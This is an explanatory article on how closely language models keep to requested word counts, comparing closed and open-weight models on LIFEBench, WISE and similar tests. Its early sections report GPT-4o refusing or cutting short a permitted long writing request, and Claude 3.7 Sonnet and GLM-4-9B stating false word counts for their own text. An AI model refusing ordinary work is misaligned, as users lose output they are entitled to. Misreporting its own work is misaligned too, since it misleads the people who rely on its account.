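# How closely language models keep to stated word limits, and why closed and open-weight models differ

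## Word limits, tokens and the two kinds of model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question or an instruction, called the prompt, it writes a reply. Users often state how long the reply should be, because a form has a word limit or an essay has a set length. Adherence is how closely the length of the output matches the length requested in the prompt. Models differ widely in adherence, and researchers who compare them often classify them as open-weight if outsiders can download the trained model and closed if they can't.

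When a model is asked to summarize an article in at most 100 words, the most likely failure is a summary that is too long, say 130 words. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for critiques of photographs in 50 to 150 words. About 80% of the critiques fell within the range, and the rest were all too long.

Models fail in other ways on longer requests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, asked 26 models for lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, and at the long end most outputs stopped far short. Some contained no attempt. When asked for an 8,192-word film script, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, replied with an apology that the length "goes beyond the practical scope of this platform". Other replies opened with a similar apology and then gave an outline or a first scene. Full and partial refusals were negligible up to 1,024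 words but together made up more than 10% of answers, on average, at 8,192.

A model can also report a false word count. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to expand a short story to exactly 1,024 words, using a mode that writes intermediate working before the answer. The working ran to 5,910 words and ended with "Total word count: 1024 words exactly", but the story had 1,088. The working also counted the story's nine-word opening sentence as ten words. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to append a word count to each answer, one small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, repeated the number in the instruction even when its text was a different length.

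### Four kinds of length instruction

"At most 100 words" is a cap. A floor sets a minimum, a range sets a minimum and a maximum, and an exact target allows a single length. The same answer can pass one of these and fail another:

| Kind | Wording | An 80-word answer | A 120-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | at most 100 words | passes | fails |
| Floor | at least 100 words | fails | passes |
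| Range | between 50 and 150 words | passes | passes |
| Exact target | exactly 100 words | fails | fails |

An 80-word answer meets a limit of at most 100 words but falls 20% short of a target of exactly 100. The penalty for that shortfall depends on the test's scoring formula.

A model can meet any maximum word limit with a one-word answer and most minimums by rambling, but neither works for an exact target. In LIFEBench, almost all models scored above 90 out of 100 on maximums higher than 2,048 words, probably because they seldom write that much. On minimums of 512 words or fewer, where an answer of ordinary length is often enough, 23 of the 26 models scored above 90. GPT-4o averaged 97.0 on maximums, 72.6 on minimums and 49.1 on exact targets, so the claim that a model "follows word limits" means little unless it includes the kind of limit.

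A high cap also seems to lead models to write more, even though it only sets a maximum. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) had eight models write on 28 topics under several caps. At caps of 50 to 200 words, output lengths stayed close to the cap. At 1,000 words, the models' average lengths ranged from 280 to 881 words, all within the limit. Yet every model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much under that cap as it did with no limit.

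Everyday wording often leaves it unclear whether a word count is exact or approximate. OpenAI's help page on response length recommends prompts such as "Write a 50-word summary" and includes a sample request for "~80 words". A strict checker would treat the 50 words as an exact target and fail a 53-word summary that most readers would accept.

### Words, tokens and the end of a text

Studies differ in what they count as a word. Ghiasvand and colleagues count stretches of text between spaces, so "well-lit" is one word. LIFEBench counts runs of letters, digits and apostrophes, so "well-lit" is two. A text close to its limit can therefore pass under one method and fail under the other.

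Models do not work in words at all. A piece of software called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the model reads and writes only these. Here is a sentence of six words:

The / summary / oversimplifies / the / committee's / findings.

A tokenizer might cut the same sentence into ten tokens:

The / summary / over / simpl / ifies / the / committee / 's / findings / .

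Model families use different tokenizers, which split text differently, so no fixed rule converts words to tokens. Anthropic's *Reducing latency*, an advice page from the time of its Claude 3 models, recommended limiting the number of sentences or paragraphs rather than words, on the ground that models count tokens instead of words. Xie and Lee (2025) argue in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* that models overshoot and undershoot because they cannot reliably keep an internal count of tokens either.

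Services that run models also let a programmer set a maximum number of tokens. The service counts tokens as the model produces them and cuts the text off at the maximum, even in mid-sentence. Nothing enforces a word limit in the prompt, so the model has to end its text in time. OpenAI's sample request uses both, with "~80 words" in the prompt and a maximum of 120 tokens in the settings. That allows one and a half tokens per word, so the token limit should cut off only answers that run well over 80 words. According to the same page, there is no setting for a minimum, so a programmer can only ask for one in the prompt.

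A word count doesn't show whether a model completed its response or hit the token limit, so careful testers distinguish the two. Anthropic's service labels them differently, according to its *Stop reasons and fallback*. Ghiasvand and colleagues allowed 200 tokens per photograph critique, which they estimated at roughly 175 to 190 words. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, 49.6% of critiques fell within the requested range, but 92.1% lacked closing punctuation, which the study takes as a sign that they were cut off. At least 41.7% of the critiques must therefore have been both within range and missing closing punctuation. Most of the critiques counted as compliant were thus probably that length because they were cut off, and the model's real adherence was worse than its score.

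A token limit does not explain GPT-4o's refusal to write 8,192 words, because the service allowed it 16,384 output tokens, two for every word requested.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software picks one (usually with some randomness), and the model runs again on the text with that token added. The vocabulary includes an end-of-text token, which the reader never sees. The text ends when the software picks that token, unless a limit cuts it off first.

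The procedure has no separate word counter. An answer stays under a cap of 100 words only if the end-of-text token becomes likely enough to be chosen before the limit. An exact target is much harder to hit, because that token has to stay unlikely for 99 words and then be chosen immediately after the hundredth. If the text had a 1% chance of ending after each of the first 99 words, it would reach word 100 only 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%, of the time. Real models are most likely to stop at the ends of sentences and paragraphs, which helps with coherence but makes an arbitrary word count harder to hit.

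### Stages of training

Training sets these probabilities, usually in four stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of general text. Few web pages or books open with a word count that the text then matches, so pretraining presumably gives the model little practice in matching the length of a text to a number in an instruction.

Everything after this is post-training. It normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting instruction-tuned model as one trained further on human-written pairs of instructions and responses. Some of those instructions may specify a length, and the responses may or may not match it.

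Preference training comes next. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the one judged better. The judge might not count the words when comparing them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a model that has learned human preferences, in which case this stage merges with the previous one and the combination is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score can also come from a program that checks something definite, such as the word count, and is then called a verifiable reward. The order above is typical, but developers repeat, mix or skip stages.

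### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them. A closed model's weights are unpublished, and people can use the model only through its maker's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if its maker doesn't publish the training data.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe what outsiders can learn about each kind of model. With a closed model, outsiders send text in and get text back. The service may also use a hidden system prompt (instructions from the maker that precede the user's own), filters, other components and an undisclosed method of picking tokens. Some services report probabilities for the text they return, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that exposes the model's internal states.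 This seriously hampers the study of length, because a hidden instruction to answer briefly would affect every measurement, and a tester could not separate its effect from the model's own behaviour. Makers also replace versions under the same name and retire old ones, so a measurement may be impossible to repeat.

An open-weight model removes most of these problems. A researcher can keep a fixed copy, run it without the surrounding product, and inspect its internal states. They can also read the probability of every possible next token at each step, including the end-of-text token.

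Weights alone do not show how a model came to behave as it does. Finding that out also takes the training data and code, which only a few developers release. *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training* (2025) classes models such as OLMo and Pythia as fully transparent because their developers share more than the weights, including the pretraining text and fine-tuning examples. Outsiders could in principle count how many of those models' training examples asked for 100 words and how many of the answers complied. They cannot do this for most open-weight models or for any of the well-known closed ones.

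The label describes who can access a model's weights and doesn't reliably indicate how the model was trained. The same maker may publish one model's weights and withhold another's. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which compares models on an unrelated task, lists Qwen-3.5 397B as open-weight and Qwen-3.6-Plus as closed. OpenAI, best known for closed models, has also released the weights of GPT-OSS 120B. Withholding weights cannot by itself make a model better at stopping after 100 words, so if closed models keep closer to word limits, the cause must be something else that is more common among closed models.

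### The three proposed explanations

People usually offer three explanations for the difference between closed and open-weight models. The first is the fine-tuning objective. Makers of closed models may use post-training that rewards hitting a requested length, where other makers only train theirs to imitate examples. The second is training data coverage. A model may keep to the lengths and kinds of instruction that were common in its training examples and miss those that were rare. The third is the alignment strategy. Training meant to make a model helpful, thorough or cautious may make its answers longer or shorter than requested, and makers may differ in how well they limit this effect.

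Versions of all three explanations have been offered for gaps on other tasks. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could satisfy more simultaneous constraints than open models, and suggests that the reason is "possibly" better data or methods such as RLHF. *COLE* (2025), a test of French language understanding, credits proprietary data and extensive post-training. It argues against size as the explanation because even the "mini" versions of leading closed models beat larger open-weight ones. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of how models behave under pressure, closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41. The paper attributes the gap to greater investment in alignment training at the major laboratories, and cites GPT-OSS 120B, which ranked seventh of 24 models, as a sign that the same investment can close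 it.

These guesses about the cause are reasonable, but each is inferred from a difference in scores on tasks other than keeping to a word limit, without access to the closed models' training. Larger model size, reasoning before the answer, and the design of the test could each produce a similar gap in adherence, even with no difference in fine-tuning, data or alignment.

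## How adherence to a word limit is measured

The simplest measure of adherence is the strict pass rate, the share of outputs that follow the length instruction. For exact targets, Xie and Lee call it exact match. The pass rate is easy to interpret, but it ignores the size of a miss. If the request is for exactly 100 words, a 101-word answer and a 400-word answer count as the same failure.

Some testers allow a margin of error. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Retkowski and Waibel (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to summarize video transcripts and accepted any summary within 10% of the requested length. The model passed 84.0% of the time at 100 words and 26.8% at 200. A percentage margin allows a larger error, counted in words, for longer texts, so a 10% margin allows 20 words either way at a target of 200 but only one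 at a target of 16.

Other testers measure the size of each miss. The mean absolute error is the average number of words by which outputs miss their targets, whether over or under. The mean absolute percentage deviation divides each miss by its target before averaging, so that short and long requests can be compared. A miss of 100 words is 625% of a 16-word target and about 1% of an 8,192-word one.

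Pass rates and average deviations can rank the same two models differently. Xie and Lee asked models for passages of exactly N words, with N from 1 to 1,000. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed by 24% on average and hit the exact length 1.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before answering, missed by 139% on average but hit the exact length 14.1% of the time. GPT-4.1 would therefore be better for someone who wants roughly 500 words, though someone who needs an exact length and can keep retrying might prefer DeepSeek-R1.

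An average deviation also gives a lot of weight to a few extreme outputs. If a model writes 2,000 words when asked for 16, that one answer deviates by 12,400% and can outweigh hundreds of good ones.

### Signed deviations and the length score

LIFEBench's length deviation (LD) keeps the direction of the miss:

LD = (output length − requested length) / requested length

For a target of 100 words, an 80-word output has an LD of −0.2, or −20%, and a 120-word output has an LD of +20%. The sign is useful for a single answer but misleading in an average, because overshoots and undershoots cancel. If a model answers two requests for 64 words with an empty reply and a 128-word one, its deviations of −100% and +100% average to zero, the same as for a model that hit the target both times. Zhang and colleagues give this example, and for exact targets they drop the signs before averaging.

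"Length deviation" is not a standard term, however. Retkowski and Waibel also use it, but for the average number of words by which summaries miss the target. Their figure for 200-word summaries is 33.4 words, or about 17% of the target.

To summarize many requests in one number, LIFEBench converts each deviation into a length score from 0 to 100. For an exact target there are two formulas, where e is about 2.718:

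- Output shorter than the target: 100·e^(5·LD)
- Output at or above the target: 100·e^(−2·LD)

With the same target of 100 words, an output of 120 words has an LD of 0.2 and scores 100·e^(−0.4), or about 67, while an output of 80 words has an LD of −0.2 and scores 100·e^(−1), or about 37. Zhang and colleagues chose the constants 5 and 2 because a user can cut surplus text more easily than write what is missing. That judgement about what users want is reasonable for a draft, but it doesn't suit a strict limit. A form with a 100-word limit would accept 80 words and reject 150, yet the formulas give both the same score.

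Here is how several measures treat different answers to a request for exactly 100 words:

| Output | Exact match | Within 10% | Absolute deviation | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 words | fails | fails | 20% | 37 |
| 95 words | fails | passes | 5% | 78 |
| 100 words | passes | passes | 0% | 100 |
| 105 words | fails | passes | 5% | 90 |
| 120 words | fails | fails | 20% | 67 |
| 200 words | fails | fails | 100% | 14 |

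One example in the LIFEBench paper doesn't match the paper's scoring formula. It gives a 50% overshoot a score of 22.3, which would require the formula's constant to be 3. The paper twice states the constant as 2, which gives a score of 36.8, so the example is probably wrong.

When the limit is a maximum, LIFEBench gives 100 to any output within it and applies the overshoot formula to longer ones. When the limit is a minimum, it gives 100 to any output that reaches it and applies the undershoot formula to shorter ones. An output that breaks the limit still gets partial credit, so a model can average a high score while often breaking the limit. For example, a model that exceeded every maximum by 5% would still average about 90.

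How much credit a near miss gets depends on the test. *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual test of instruction following, scores adherence to caps and ranges on a scale of 0 to 1. Its formula is 1 − 20R², where R is the distance past the limit as a fraction of that limit, so the score reaches zero at about 22% over. A 120-word answer to a 100-word cap gets 0.2 out of 1 in MaXIFE, 67 out of 100 in LIFEBench, and zero from a strict checker. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear formula, one minus the absolute deviation, as a training reward. The same behaviour may therefore score 80 on one test and 60 on another.

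### Why an average length says little about a cap

Some studies, including *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, report the average length of a model's answers as a share of the cap. This doesn't measure adherence, because an answer is within the cap whether it uses a third of the allowed words or nearly all of them.

*RECOM* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for answers to Reddit questions, shows how much that share can vary. The study told its five open-weight models to answer in under 50 words. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 11.9 words and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.8. The human reference replies had a median of 17 words, so the shorter answers were hardly too short. Llama's average does not show how many of its answers exceeded 50 words.

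Two models can have nearly the same average length but exceed a word limit at very different rates. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) asked models for military planning briefs of at most 3,000 words. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 2,811 words and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 2,819. Yet 39 of Claude Fable's 50 briefs (78%) exceeded the limit, compared with 10 of Kimi's 30 (33%). A content filter had stopped nine of Claude Fable's briefs mid-sentence, which lowered its average.

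Token limits can distort an average in the same way. In the photograph-critique study by Ghiasvand and colleagues, some of the wordiest critiques would presumably have run longer without the 200-token limit, so the recorded overshoot is a minimum. A token limit distorts the pass rate for a cap less, provided it is well above the word limit, because an answer that the service cuts off at 180 words has still broken a cap of 150.

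### What counts as a word

All of these measures start from a word count, so their results depend on the counting rule. For example, if a model is asked for exactly five words and replies "Answer: The shop didn't re-open.", whether it complied depends on how the label, the contraction and the hyphenated word are counted.

| Counting rule | Count |
|---|---|
| A reader who ignores the label "Answer:" | 4 |
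| Splitting at spaces | 5 |
| Runs of letters, digits and apostrophes | 6 |
| Runs of letters, digits and underscores | 7 |

LIFEBench's rule gives a count of six words. Retkowski and Waibel use the rule that gives seven, which they apply with NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. This rule splits words at apostrophes as well as hyphens, so "didn't" becomes "didn" and "t". Only the program that splits at spaces would pass this answer.

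Splitting text at spaces counts any symbol with a space on either side as a word, including the symbols models often use for formatting. A number sign in front of a heading adds one word, and five hyphens used as bullets add five. Testers also have to decide whether to count the heading itself, or an opening line such as "Here is your summary". These choices barely matter at a target of 1,000 words but can decide the result at a target of ten.

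Chinese needs a different counting rule because it is written without spaces between words, so a program that splits at spaces could count a whole paragraph as one word. LIFEBench counts each Chinese character as one unit and adds any English words. MaXIFE splits at spaces for languages in the Latin alphabet and counts characters for East Asian ones. A Chinese word often has two or more characters, so a target of 100 requires less text in Chinese than in English. Nearly all models score worse in Chinese on LIFEBench, but part of that difference may come from the change of unit.

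Adherence also depends on the unit of length in the prompt. When Retkowski and Waibel asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 100 tokens instead of 100 words, the share of summaries within 10% of the target fell from 84.0% to 8.1%, and the summaries averaged 162 tokens. When asked for three sentences, the model wrote exactly three 98.6% of the time. Any claim that a model can or can't control length therefore needs to specify the unit.

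### The wording of the instruction

After fixing the measure, the counter and the target, a tester still has to choose how to phrase the request. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (October 2026), by Zhan, Hu and colleagues, studies how much that choice matters. They call their test WISE (Wording Invariance and Sensitivity Evaluation).

WISE has 100 short factual or explanatory tasks, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system. Each task has an exact target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, with 25 tasks at each length. Zhan and colleagues tested thirteen models from seven providers. For each prompt wording, each model answered every task three times, giving 300 answers. They sent no system prompt and limited outputs to 120 tokens. A program counted words by splitting the complete output at spaces, and passed an answer only if the count matched the target exactly.

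The first panel compared six ways of making the same request. These are the pooled results for eleven models, without two Gemini models whose outputs raised separate problems:

| Wording | Pass rate | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | 0.67 words |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | 0.71 words |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | 0.83 words |
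| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | 0.91 words |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | 1.00 words |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | 2.96 words |

When the prompt asked for "exactly N" words, half the answers failed, but the average miss was less than one word. Most failures at these lengths must therefore have been small, and a graded measure would have made the models look much better. Changing the wording to "avoid any number other than N" cut the pass rate by 20.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 29.0) and quadrupled the average miss.

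The table doesn't support the idea that negative phrasing confuses the models. The double negative at the top of the table did as well as the plain request, and one of the two "avoid" wordings lost only 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

Zhan and colleagues then ran a control panel to separate the effect of negation from the effects of sentence length and word order. It covered the nine models whose settings they could match to the first panel. "Answer using exactly N words" scored 54.9%. A longer positive version, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words", scored 48.2%. Moving the number to the end, as in "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", lowered the score to 36.7%. The "avoid any number" wording scored 33.8%, 2.9 points lower. A positive wording can thus reduce adherence almost as much as the negative one.

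The study attributes the effect to a mixture of length, word order, negation and sentence structure. A simpler explanation may be the phrase "exactly N words", which appears in every wording that lost less than seven points and in none that lost more. That would make sense if models had seen the phrase often in training, but the study didn't vary it on its own, so the pattern is only suggestive.

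Individual models differed widely from the pooled figures. In the control panel, the pass rate of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 49.3% to 5.0% under the "avoid any number" wording, while that of the larger Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 80.7% to 83.0%. Opus's pass rate dropped to 35.7% with a different sentence, which put the number at the end.

A third panel tested whether the "avoid any number" wording was just one unlucky phrase. It repeated that wording and the plain one, and added four more:

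| Wording | Pass rate | Too short | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.2% | 31.5% | 19.3% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0% | 52.1% | 13.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 27.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 25.2% | 40.1% | 34.6% |
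| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% | 44.0% | 37.3% |

Adherence was clearly worse with all five avoidance and exclusion wordings than with the plain one, though in different ways. With "Use no word count except N", 9.3% of answers had two words or fewer, compared with 0.5% with the plain wording. Asked for the largest planet in five words, DeepSeek Chat wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet" with the plain wording and just "Jupiter" with the "except" wording. Some models may have treated the "except" wording as a request for a short answer.

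The wording also changed how the models ranked. Of the 54 model pairs that had a clear order under both the plain wording and "Use no word count except N", 13 (24.1%) swapped places. For the other four wordings, the figure ranged from 7.4% to 18.5%. Under the "except" wording, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is open-weight, rose from seventh to third. Opus scored 80.7% to DeepSeek's 52.7% under the plain wording, but 24.0% to DeepSeek's 31.7% under the "except" wording. A test that uses only one wording can therefore rank a closed model above an open-weight one when another wording would reverse their order.

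Five annotators read the six wordings of the third panel at each of the four targets and judged whether each one required exactly N words. They said yes at least 90% of the time for every wording. They unanimously said yes to "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet that wording lowered the models' scores by 12.2 points. Five people is a small sample, but it would probably have revealed an ambiguity serious enough to explain the models' failures.

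Wording mattered less when the target was looser. When Zhan and colleagues asked for 8 to 12 words, the six models in that comparison passed 89.4% of the time with a positive instruction and 80.6% with an "avoid" one. Wording also affected tasks unrelated to length. The "avoid" version cut the pass rate from 77.4% to 44.3% when models had to use a given keyword exactly once, but raised it from 13.1% to 20.6% when they had to return data in JSON, a strict format. There seems to be no general rule about which phrasing is safest.

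These are also very short targets, all in English. Checking whether a sentence has eight words is a different problem from stopping near 1,000, so the results may not carry over to longer texts. More importantly, most benchmarks use one template per instruction, so their scores mix a model's ability to hit a length with its response to that template's wording.

### Unstable and unusable scores

The panels also happen to test repeatability, because each included the instruction "Answer using exactly N words" with the same 100 tasks. Most models scored about the same each time, such as Claude Opus 4.8 with 82.3%, 80.7% and 80.7%. DeepSeek Chat scored 36.3% in the first panel, 34.0% in the avoidance panel and 49.3% in the control panel, although Zhan and colleagues always requested it under the same endpoint name (the label that selects the model). No other model in all three panels varied by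 more than seven points. Each score is based on 300 answers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the jump, but the study doesn't give a cause.

The jump is large enough to change how models compare. DeepSeek Chat was 18 points behind Claude Haiku 4.5 in the first panel, but the two tied at 49.3% in the control panel.

The two Gemini models, both closed models from Google, rarely passed under the plain wording in the first panel. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 9.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 6.7%, almost always at the five-word target. Across the six wordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 30.4% of the time at five words and never at 8, 10 or 12. Its saved answers did not get longer when the prompt asked for more words, averaging 3.7 words when the target was 5 and 2.9 words when the target was 12.

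Zhan and colleagues treated this as a floor effect, meaning that scores were too low for a change of wording to have a visible effect. A model met their criterion if its pass rate was at most 1% at every target above five words and its average length changed by less than one word as the target rose from 5 to 12. Both Gemini models met it in both experiments, so the researchers excluded them from the main results.

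It is unclear whether the models really wrote such short answers. The saved outputs had at most 15 tokens, far below the 120-token limit, and the researchers found no error messages. But about a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's saved answers were empty, and the researchers had not kept the raw responses, the stop reason returned by the service, or the labels that separate hidden working from the answer, so they couldn't rule out that their software had saved only part of each reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash is probably capable of writing eight words, since it was also among the models in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, where every model averaged at least 280 words under a 1,000-word cap.

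Including the two omitted models would lower the average pass rate under the plain wording from 49.5% to 43.1%. Both are closed models, so only the closed group's average would fall.

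## How far closed and open-weight models differ

Closed models score higher on average than open-weight models in both LIFEBench and WISE when asked for an exact length. In LIFEBench, the smallest open-weight models account for nearly all of the gap. In WISE, the gap is wide, and neither model size nor age easily explains it. When given a maximum or a range, the best recent open-weight models keep to the limit about as well as closed models.

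### LIFEBench

Zhang and colleagues started from 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 questions to answer, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 documents to summarize, each 10,000 to 15,000 words long. They combined each task with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of instruction (an exact target, a maximum or a minimum), for a total of 10,800 prompts. Each model could write up to 65,536 tokens, or its own maximum if lower.

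In the results below, the average miss is the mean absolute deviation on exact targets, and the other figures are length scores out of 100. A number such as 8B in a model's name is the model's size in billions of weights. Some models appear twice, once with a reasoning mode (marked "Thinking") and once without.

| Model | Kind | Exact target | Average miss | Cap | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
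| o3-mini | closed | 75.4 | 13% | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | closed | 61.3 | 33% | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 60.0 | 28% | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-32B Thinking | open-weight | 57.8 | 23% | 93.0 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | open-weight | 57.7 | 23% | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | open-weight | 57.6 | 19% | 97.2 | 87.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | 55.4 | 30% | 96.8 | 90.1 |
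| DeepSeek-V3 | open-weight | 54.3 | 27% | 96.7 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | open-weight | 52.1 | 22% | 95.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 51.9 | 31% | 90.3 | 74.0 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | closed | 50.6 | 29% | 97.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | open-weight | 50.6 | 28% | 93.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 49.1 | 31% | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | closed | 48.7 | 23% | 99.9 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | closed | 48.4 | 36% | 95.2 | 84.7 |
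| o1-mini | closed | 48.3 | 35% | 89.7 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 47.7 | 36% | 93.8 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | closed | 44.0 | 53% | 90.2 | 91.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | open-weight | 42.4 | 61% | 88.8 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | open-weight | 38.1 | 70% | 82.3 | 71.8 |
| LongWriter-GLM4-9B | open-weight | 37.4 | 52% | 90.9 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | open-weight | 37.3 | 36% | 97.6 | 71.0 |
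| GLM-4-9B | open-weight | 35.2 | 40% | 95.9 | 68.3 |
| LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B | open-weight | 31.9 | 102% | 84.1 | 79.0 |
| Suri-I-ORPO (7B) | open-weight | 27.4 | 506% | 79.7 | 75.2 |
| Mistral-7B | open-weight | 26.7 | 84% | 85.9 | 63.0 |

The top three entries are closed, the next three are open-weight models from the Qwen3 family, and the last eight are all open-weight. Seven of those eight have only 7 to 9 billion weights. (The paper's own table gives 8B and 7B as the sizes of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which their names show to be misprints.)

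Zhang and colleagues don't average the two groups. The simple mean of their exact-target scores is 53.9 for the 11 closed entries and 46.5 for the 12 general-purpose open-weight ones. Including the two LongWriter models and Suri, which are specialized for long texts, would lower the open-weight mean to 43.6.

Splitting the open-weight entries by size changes the picture. These are again simple means:

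| Group | Exact target | Cap | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (11 entries) | 53.9 | 95.4 | 86.8 |
| Open-weight, 32B and larger (8 entries) | 52.5 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Open-weight, 7B to 9B (4 entries) | 34.3 | 90.4 | 68.5 |

On exact targets, the large open-weight entries average 1.4 points below the closed ones, but their median is higher (53.2 against 50.6). The gap in averages depends on o3-mini, without which the closed average drops to 51.8. The five closed entries without a reasoning mode average 50.7, against 51.4 for the five large open-weight ones, so reasoning modes don't hide a gap. On floors, though, a modest gap remains.

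The closed group includes three models that OpenAI sells as "mini", though it doesn't publish their sizes. Keeping them while dropping small open-weight models could be unfair to the closed group, but they average 58.5, so removing them would lower the closed average to 52.2.

All of these averages give equal weight to 16-word and 8,192-word requests, so someone who wants a 100-word summary learns little from a model's overall score. Up to 128 words, o3-mini always scored above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70. Between 256 and 2,048 words, o3-mini stayed above 70, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 81 to 37. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored above 40.

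Open-weight models did well at extreme lengths. Zhang and colleagues also set a minimum of 32,768 words, or roughly a model's own maximum where that was lower. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the minimum in the longest tenth of their outputs. In the longest quarter, only Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B did, both open-weight. The comparison is uneven because some models had lower minimums, but the results show no sign of an advantage for closed models.

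### WISE

The gap is much wider in WISE, which requires exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and gives no credit for near misses. The first two columns of results show pass rates for the instruction "Answer using exactly N words" in two separate runs. The last column shows how often a model stayed within 8 to 12 words. A dash means Zhan and colleagues did not test the model there or left it out of that comparison.

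| Model | Kind | Exact, first panel | Exact, control panel | 8 to 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 82.3% | 80.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 62.7% | 58.3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 58.3% | 59.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | closed | 55.3% | 53.7% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 55.0% | 59.3% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 54.7% | 49.3% | 73.7% |
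| GPT-4o mini | closed | 53.7% | 58.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | probably open-weight | 36.3% | 49.3% | 92.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 34.3% | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | open-weight | 26.7% | – | – |
| Mistral Small | probably open-weight | 24.7% | 26.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 9.7% | – | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | closed | 6.7% | – | – |

In the first panel, the six closed models other than Gemini average 61.2% and the five open-weight models average 35.4%, using simple means of the published rates. Individual models change rank depending on the wording, but the closed average is 17 to 37 points higher than the open-weight average for all ten wordings in the first and third panels.

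Zhan and colleagues used the models through hosted services instead of downloading them, so some of the open-weight labels are uncertain. Three of the five models are safe to call open-weight. Ghiasvand and colleagues list Kimi K2.6 that way, and Qwen 3.6 35B has a public model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing model weights. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a test of general instruction following, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro as open-weight. DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Small are less certain because the researchers requested them as "deepseek-chat" and "mistral-small-latest", names that don't identify a fixed version. Both makers publish weights for other models, so "open-weight" is a reasonable guess. Without these two, the open-weight average is 38.7%, and the gap is still more than 22 points.

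Size and age don't easily explain the gap. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model and a small one judging by its name, passed 53.7% of the time. That is almost level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026 and has 1.6 trillion weights (it uses 49 billion of them for any one token). GPT-4o mini was also far ahead of Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 35B, both from 2026. Something in how OpenAI and Anthropic train their models, or in how their services run them, may help with very short exact counts, but WISE can't separate those two possibilities.

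The 26-point gap should be treated with caution, because Zhan and colleagues designed the test to compare wordings within a model. They warn that pass rates are not directly comparable across providers because the settings differed. Nine models ran at a fixed low level of randomness, while the other four used whatever settings their services accepted.

If the two Gemini models' near-zero scores reflect real behaviour and not a fault in how the researchers' software saved the answers, the average for closed models falls to 47.9% and their gap with open-weight models halves.

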